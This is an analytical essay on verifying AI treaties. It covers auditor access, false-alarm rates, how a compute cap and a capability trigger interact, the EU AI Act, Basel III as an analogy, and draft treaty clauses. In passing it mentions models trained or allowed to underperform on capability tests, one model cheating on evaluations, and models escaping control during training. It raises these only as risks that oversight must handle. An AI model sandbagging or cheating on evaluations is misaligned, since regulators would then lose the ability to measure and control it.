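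The government could vary how much access auditors have. At the lower end, a company would answer set questions or run benchmarks for them. Auditors with an employee's access to internal systems could follow up on anything that looked odd. They could also work in the company's offices or take readings directly from its network. As a precedent, Scher points out that American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors since 1978.

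An AI system that reviewed all of a company's code could also look for both training methods that undermined the cap and training that taught a model to fail capability tests. It could report only suspected violations and keep the rest confidential. Inspectors would have to confirm that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. Using the same reviewer or team of auditors for both limits also brings back the risk of missing violations of both for the same reason.

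These arrangements are much harder to transfer to an agreement between the United States and China. A government can appoint auditors for its own companies, but two rival governments would have to agree on the auditors. Physical tampering is also a greater concern. The AI Futures Project doubts that an American company would tamper with its own data centres to defeat software checks, but a state could do that or interfere with equipment before it arrived. The group therefore wants network taps and other hardware to verify an international agreement.

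Each government would also worry that the other's auditors were spies. Baker and colleagues think a neutral organisation would be easier to trust, but it would take longer to create and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. One compromise they suggest is a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. AI auditors have the advantage that their memory can be wiped after an inspection, though it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

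A second limit might need only a few more auditors and a good testing team within one country, but between rival countries it would require each side to show the other its most secret models. The AI Futures Project expects that even a simple pause might force each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time if the rivals had not prepared for it.

### False alarms

Every check sometimes accuses a developer that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that a compute check and a capability check each do so 5 percent of the time, independently of each other. A compliant developer then faces these chances of a false accusation:

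- if either alarm is enough: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 percent
- if both alarms are required: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent

The effect on missed violations is the reverse. If each check misses 40 percent of violations, accepting either alarm lowers the figure to 16 percent, but requiring both raises it to 64 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). In 1,000 inspections, 20 of which involve a real violation, the results would be:

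| Rule | False alarms | Violations caught | Violations missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 49 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| Either alarm is enough | 96 | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| Both alarms are required | 2 | 7 | 13 | 75% |

Repeated inspections make the difference larger. If both checks took place every month, a compliant developer's chance of at least one false accusation over a year would be 71 percent if either alarm were enough for an accusation, and 3 percent if both were required.

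False alarms can also have a common cause. An unusual but legal training method might produce odd power readings and a surprisingly high test score. If half of each check's false alarms arose this way, requiring both alarms would wrongly accuse about 2.6 percent of compliant developers in each round, ten times as many as before. Accepting either alarm would wrongly accuse about 7.4 percent, somewhat fewer than before.

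A regulator can investigate an alarm before punishing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the suspicious site or staff more closely, then using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off its clusters while they investigate.

Suppose either alarm triggers an investigation that clears nine in ten innocent developers and confirms eight in ten real violations. About 1 percent of compliant developers would then be falsely accused, and 33 percent of violations would escape. Both rates are lower than with a single check. However, investigators would have to examine almost a tenth of compliant developers in every round, and investigating a capability alarm could expose secrets that the ordinary inspection had protected.

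### The people who read the evidence

One criticism of Plan A is that it checks chips and research closely but sets no standard of conduct for the people who interpret the results. Someone must decide whether a gap in the compute records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and whether a developer's safety case is sound. In several of the failures that Plan A itself describes, the monitoring works but people explain away the evidence. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve risky plans because they want them to succeed, or a leader pushes ahead and dares the world to stop him.

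Plan A's supporters can answer that it relies on incentives instead of good character. A country that breaks the agreement stands to lose its newest data centres, so cheating is not in its interest. That is a good answer about deliberate cheating, but it does not cover an official who sincerely persuades himself that a worrying result is harmless.

The critics propose a public code requiring leaders as well as inspectors to tell the truth, take responsibility for their decisions and repair the harm they cause. I think their criticism is stronger than their remedy, because a promise to be honest is hard to verify. It would help more if officials recorded their reasons for dismissing an alarm and inspectors from another country could read them.

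A second limit makes this problem worse in one respect. A reluctant official can find many reasons to wait when a capability score is near the trigger, whereas there is little to dispute when a training run is twice the permitted size.

### Building the capacity

IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. A reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. IFP therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, which would decide what inspectors need to be able to prove and by when, then pay for the work.

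Hardware is one obstacle, because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for experiments might cost tens of millions. The consortium would collect equipment from AI and cloud companies and let researchers tamper with it and break it. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre to test whether all the parts work together at an acceptable cost. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop complete prototypes, as it did in the 1960s for Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the ban on most nuclear tests.

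The most useful proposal for a layered regime may be a competition in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. If the agreements included both a compute cap and a capability trigger, the organisers could measure how often each check failed and how many false alarms it raised.

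Most of this technology concerns what chips do, which matters for both limits. Capability tests would need separate money and staff, and IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. If a deal came before the technology was ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. It wants them to start tracking foreign computing power now, much as they track material for nuclear weapons.

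## Which limit governs when the two disagree

The compute cap and the capability test could disagree even if inspectors measure both accurately. A small training run might produce a model that is excellent at AI research, or an enormous one might produce a model that is poor at it. Negotiators need to decide in advance which limit governs in these cases, because once a real model is at stake, each side will know which answer suits it.

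### Four models and four rules

Suppose a compute cap prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. A capability trigger applies to any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours on research tasks. The developer of such a model may not use it for AI research until outside auditors approve the safeguards. Four models cover the possible cases:

| Model | Training compute | Time horizon | Above the cap? | Above the trigger? |
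|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and weak | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 hours | No | No |
| Small and capable | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 60 hours | No | Yes |
| Large and weak | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 hours | Yes | No |
| Large and capable | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 hours | Yes | Yes |

A developer that obeyed the cap would never train either of the large models, so a dispute over one of them would usually start when the developer asked for permission to train it. A dispute could also start after training, if the developer had miscounted its FLOP or the regulator had since lowered the cap.

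Negotiators could choose among four rules:

- The stricter limit binds. A developer must satisfy both limits, and where they conflict it follows the one that restricts it more.
- The cap is absolute. Nobody may exceed it for any reason, and test results can only add duties or lower the cap.
- Good test results lift the cap. A developer may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP if evaluations show that the model stays below the trigger.
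- Exceeding the cap creates a presumption. The developer may train the model, but the regulator treats it as a capable researcher until the developer proves otherwise.

| Rule | Small and weak | Small and capable | Large and weak | Large and capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit binds | No extra duties | No research use until auditors approve | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Cap is absolute | No extra duties | No research use until auditors approve; the cap may fall | Prohibited | Prohibited; the cap may fall |
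| Good results lift the cap | No extra duties | No research use until auditors approve | Allowed after tests | Prohibited |
| Presumption | No extra duties | No research use until auditors approve | No research use until the developer rebuts the presumption | No research use until auditors approve |

The first two rules lead to the same immediate decision about every model but have different consequences later. If the cap is absolute, a regulator that finds a 60-hour model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP can lower the cap for everyone, since runs of that size have turned out to be dangerous, whereas the stricter-limit rule leaves the cap unchanged.

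"Stricter" can also be hard to define, because the cap restricts training and the trigger restricts use. If inspectors discover a large, capable model after its developer has trained it, the cap has already failed, and only the trigger restricts what the developer does with its copy. A treaty should therefore apply both sets of duties to such a model instead of asking which is stricter.

#### Who would object

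The large, weak model would cause the most argument. Its developer could point out that it is poor at the work the agreement is meant to limit, and people who want measured capability to govern would agree. MIRI would accept losing a harmless model in order to have a limit that does not depend on tests.

Countries would also disagree about exemptions, because exemptions most benefit whoever has the most chips. Leading American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, so China would have good reason to oppose a rule that lifted the cap after good test results.

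The developer of the small, capable model could complain that it obeyed the only limit it could check beforehand. MIRI counts being able to check in advance as an advantage of compute thresholds, because people are less likely to cross them by accident. The complaint would justify leniency toward the developer, perhaps no fine for a first crossing that it reported promptly, but it would not justify letting the model do research, since the danger does not depend on what the developer expected.

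The presumption rule is the only one that permits a large, capable model to exist. AI companies would probably prefer it because they could keep training and argue their case later. It would be the least acceptable rule to anyone who worries about theft or about a model escaping control during training.

### What a low score is worth

Under the first two rules, a low score doesn't help a developer above the cap, because the cap prohibits the run anyway. If a low score can lift the cap, developers have another reason to let a model underperform, because doing so could allow a larger training run. This incentive applies to the largest models, where a mistake would matter most.

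The regulator would also have to decide before there was a finished model to test. It could have the model tested in stages. A run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could pause at 10²⁴ and again at 2 × 10²⁴, and continue only if the model remained below the trigger. But a half-trained model has not yet had the fine-tuning that makes it useful for research, so it might score poorly even if the finished version would not. Evaluators could fine-tune a copy at each stage, but this would make the tests slower and more expensive.

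Suppose developers ask to train 100 models above the cap, and 10 of them would be above the trigger. Tests miss 40 percent of the capable models and wrongly fail 5 percent of the weak ones:

| Rule | Capable models that escape all restrictions | Capable models under restrictions | Weak models without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit binds, or cap is absolute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good results lift the cap | 4 | 0 | about 86 |
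| Presumption | 4 | 6 | about 86 |

The choice depends on how much damage one unrestricted AI researcher could do and how valuable 86 harmless models would be. It also depends heavily on the 40 percent miss rate. If tests missed only 1 percent, lifting the cap would let through one capable model in every thousand requests. Current tests are far less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall above or below a 40-hour trigger depending only on how evaluators scored its cheating.

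For now, this favours an absolute cap that can be changed for all developers, without exemptions for particular ones. A general change requires evidence about many models, whereas an exemption rests on a few tests of one model whose developer badly wants it to pass.

No rule of precedence helps when both limits give the wrong answer, because then there is no disagreement to resolve.

### The European Union's presumption

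The EU AI Act uses the presumption rule and includes a separate power to deal with smaller models. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes these capabilities if the model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the heavier duties apply.

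According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify that notification may be due before training ends and that the developer bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes the rebuttal as an argument that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. On that reading, good safeguards alone would not be enough, which is sensible because a company can remove them later.

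The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As better models appear, the provider of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore argue more easily that it lacks high-impact capabilities, even though it can still do everything it could before. That may suit a law focused on the most advanced models. A treaty on automated research should instead use a fixed level of ability, because a model that can replace a research team does not become safer when a better one is built.

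#### Capable models below the threshold

The Commission can designate smaller models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used in training. The explanation that accompanies the law, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

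Research ability is not a criterion of its own, though autonomy and access to tools come close. The number of users could even be misleading, because a company might keep its best automated researcher for its own staff. The model that matters most for automated research could then have very few users.

After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before it can ask the Commission to reconsider, and it needs new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. These intervals prevent constant appeals. They would be long for a developer under a halt, but the EU's designation adds duties without stopping work.

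#### The argument over 10²⁵

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The procedure for contested models is therefore new, and the most prominent disagreement so far is over the compute threshold itself.

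Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, was among the experts who supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, even though it can change the number quickly and by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

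Raising the compute threshold would solve only half of the problem. Pinsent Masons quotes one speaker who thinks the threshold errs in both directions, because many models probably exceed it while DeepSeek reached frontier capability with less compute. He wants regulators to adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, likewise warns that a FLOP threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. A higher threshold would free large, weak models from the presumption, but more small, capable ones would also escape it, so the Commission would have to rely more on designation.

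The AI Office may be preparing to look more closely at research ability. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on technological developments, including the automation of AI research.

### American states choose who is covered

California, New York and Illinois use compute and revenue to decide which developers have duties. California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

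This is a filter, so it works differently from the EU's presumption. A developer above the compute threshold cannot avoid its duties by showing that its model is weak, while one below the threshold has no duties under this part of the law, even if its model is outstanding at AI research. Revenue widens this gap between capability and duties, because a new company with a large investment and few customers could train a frontier model and still avoid the heaviest duties.

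Thresholds based on revenue and compute leave little to dispute, because accountants can check revenue and engineers can count operations without judging what a model can do. Such thresholds work for duties like publishing a safety plan, which do limited harm if the law imposes them on the wrong company, but a halt would need a better trigger.

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, dealt more carefully with modified models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model with its own duties. The rule would still have missed a model that became a capable researcher through a small amount of fine-tuning.

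California has planned for its numbers becoming outdated. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to adopt them.

### Two limits on bank capital

Bank regulators have tried using a simple limit as a backstop to a complicated one. The two are part of Basel III, the international standards that followed the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Both limits require a bank to have enough capital, mostly money from its shareholders, to absorb losses.

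The complicated limit depends on risk. A bank multiplies each asset by a weight, such as 0 percent for safe government bonds or 100 percent for an ordinary business loan. Its Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, must be at least 6 percent of the weighted total, or 8.5 percent with a standard buffer. Large banks can calculate some of the weights with their own models, which lets them make their assets look safer than they are.

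The backstop is the leverage ratio, which ignores the weights. Tier 1 capital must be at least 3 percent of everything the bank has at stake. For a bank with $100 billion at stake, the two limits require:

| Average risk weight | Capital under the risk-weighted limit | Capital under the leverage ratio | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.7 billion | $3 billion | Leverage ratio |
| 35% | $2.98 billion | $3 billion | Nearly equal |
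| 60% | $5.1 billion | $3 billion | Risk-weighted limit |

A bank subject to two capital limits must satisfy both, so the higher amount governs. Applying this stricter-limit rule doesn't require a court, because each limit produces a dollar amount of capital.

#### When the backstop began to bind

The table also shows that a backstop meant to catch hidden risk can give a bank a reason to take more risk. A bank with an average risk weight of 20 percent could replace $15 billion of government bonds with business loans and raise its average to 35 percent without needing more capital.

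The United States made this more likely by requiring its largest banking groups to hold a leverage ratio of 5 percent instead of 3 from 2018, and their main bank subsidiaries 6 percent. In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve bought vast amounts of government bonds, which left banks with far more reserves, their deposits at the central bank. Reserves have a risk weight of zero, but the leverage ratio counts them in full. The Federal Reserve excluded reserves and Treasury bonds from the groups' leverage calculation for a year, then let the exclusion expire.

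In November 2025 American regulators loosened the rule permanently. They argued that the leverage ratio had too often become the binding limit, which discouraged large banks from safe, low-profit business such as trading Treasury bonds. For banking groups, they replaced the fixed 2 extra percentage points with half of each group's surcharge for its importance to the financial system. A group with a 2 percent surcharge now needs a ratio of 4 percent (3 + 1) instead of 5. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had opposed the plan because it would greatly reduce the capital in the groups' bank subsidiaries.

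AI negotiators could learn from how regulators set and changed this backstop. A compute cap set far below the level at which capability triggers apply would govern nearly every decision, and developers would focus on getting more research ability out of each permitted FLOP. American regulators changed the ratio by general rule instead of exempting one bank, and the 2020 exclusion had an end date from the start.

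#### Where the comparison fails

FLOP and research ability have no common unit, so nobody can calculate which requirement is higher, and an AI treaty therefore needs a written rule of precedence. Basel III does not need one because its two bank limits measure the same thing in the same unit.

A bank that falls short of its capital requirement can usually raise more capital or sell assets. A developer can delete a model it should not have trained, but this doesn't remove copies that somebody else has already made. Regulators can also use long records of bank losses to set the percentages, but nobody has comparable records for automated AI research. Capital equal to 3 percent of a bank's exposure absorbs as large a share of losses ten years later, while a fixed number of FLOP achieves more every year because algorithms improve.

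A backstop for AI should therefore be tighter relative to the finer limit than the backstop for banks is. Bank regulators could learn from experience whether the leverage ratio was too tight or too loose, because a bank failure is expensive but recoverable.

### Clauses for a treaty

Neither the EU's law nor MIRI's draft settles every conflict between two limits:

| Question | EU AI Act | MIRI draft |
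|---|---|---|
| What happens above the compute limit? | Heavier duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Prohibition, apart from approved exemptions |
| What about a capable model below it? | The Commission may designate it | The technical body may pause training runs above 10²² FLOP |
| What deadlines apply? | Two weeks to notify; at least six months before a designated developer can request reassessment | 36 hours for an accused country to acknowledge a concern, and 5 days to explain |
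| Who can change the number? | The Commission, by delegated act | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

#### Precedence

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to an absolute cap, since evaluations can lead to new thresholds but a good score does not by itself excuse a developer from the existing one. It grants exemptions by purpose, for example for self-driving vehicles. It also includes a much harsher presumption than the EU's. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it aims to create superintelligence, and the draft provides no specific way to rebut this.

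A treaty with both limits could state the rule this way: "Every training run and every model must comply with both limits. A test result may add duties or lower the compute cap, but may not authorise a run above it." Any exemption for a purpose such as medicine should still require capability tests, because a model trained for one purpose may also be good at another.

The treaty must also specify how to count operations. Chips can perform them on numbers of different precision, which could give two totals for the same run. Scher and colleagues use whichever of two methods gives the higher total. A similar rule for capability would use the highest score from any approved test method, so that a developer could not choose the method that gives the lowest score.

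#### Interim measures

The rule that applies during a dispute determines who benefits from delay. If a developer may keep using a contested model, it has an incentive to question the tests and ask for more tests. If it must stop, it will want the dispute resolved quickly, but a rival government could then hold up its work by raising weak objections.

MIRI's draft requires a country that discovers a run above the compute limit to report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft's dispute procedure has no equivalent rule for when two countries interpret a finished model's test results differently.

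In that case, a treaty could require the developer to stop training the model further, stop all use of it for AI research, and secure every copy. Customers could keep using it for other work. The restrictions should end after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless a neutral panel finds enough evidence to extend them.

#### Deadlines and deadlock

Scher and colleagues chose five days for an explanation because AI moves quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they used as a model, allows ten days. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country must grant access within 24 hours.

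Five days may be enough to produce records of a training run, but not to settle a dispute about a model's research ability. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment at Anthropic. If time horizons double every four months, those of the best models elsewhere would grow by about 55 percent in that time. A treaty could set a deadline of a few days for compute records and about a month for capability tests, and keep the interim measures in force throughout.

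Deadlines help little if nobody can make the final decision. Under MIRI's draft, either country's inspectors can block a monitored run from starting. Once the run has started, either country can veto an order to pause it, so the run continues if they disagree.

Either the United States or China could also veto an inspection of its own suspected sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country could still impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force. Scher and colleagues include these protective actions to deter cheating, but using them to resolve a dispute over a test score would be dangerous.

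One remedy is a panel of three experts, in which each country appoints one and those two choose the third. A majority could extend interim measures or order an inspection, while the council kept control of policy. The EU's procedural rules are a partial precedent because they let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Great powers may refuse to let a panel overrule them, but they might accept one whose decisions lasted only 30 or 60 days.

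#### Revising the numbers

MIRI's draft treats the thresholds as technical details. Amending the main text is a separate procedure that requires consensus in the Executive Council. Other members may suggest amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. All members meet every three years to review the agreement.

Three years is a long time between reviews of a compute cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would permit 27 times as much effective compute by the first review. Scher and colleagues recognise that the interval may need to be shorter. Under their proposal, emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless both countries agree to keep them.

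The treaty could reverse that default for the cap. If evaluators found at a six-monthly check that algorithms had become twice as efficient, the cap would fall by half unless both countries voted to keep it. Either country could then secure the lower cap by vetoing the old one. Scher and colleagues share the concern that a technical body could be overzealous. To guard against this, the treaty could restrict automatic cuts to this formula and require consensus for any other change.

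European financial law takes a similar approach. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026) describes rules on how large a firm's derivatives positions can grow before it must settle trades through a clearing house. The Commission adopted the thresholds together with mechanisms that trigger a review of them, so officials can reconsider the numbers without waiting for political pressure.

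The capability trigger needs its own procedure for replacing saturated tests, since a new test could accidentally raise or lower the trigger. Evaluators should run the old and new tests on the same older models and set the new trigger so that the same models fall above it as before. Until they finish, the old trigger should remain in force, and any model too capable for the old test to measure should count as above the trigger.
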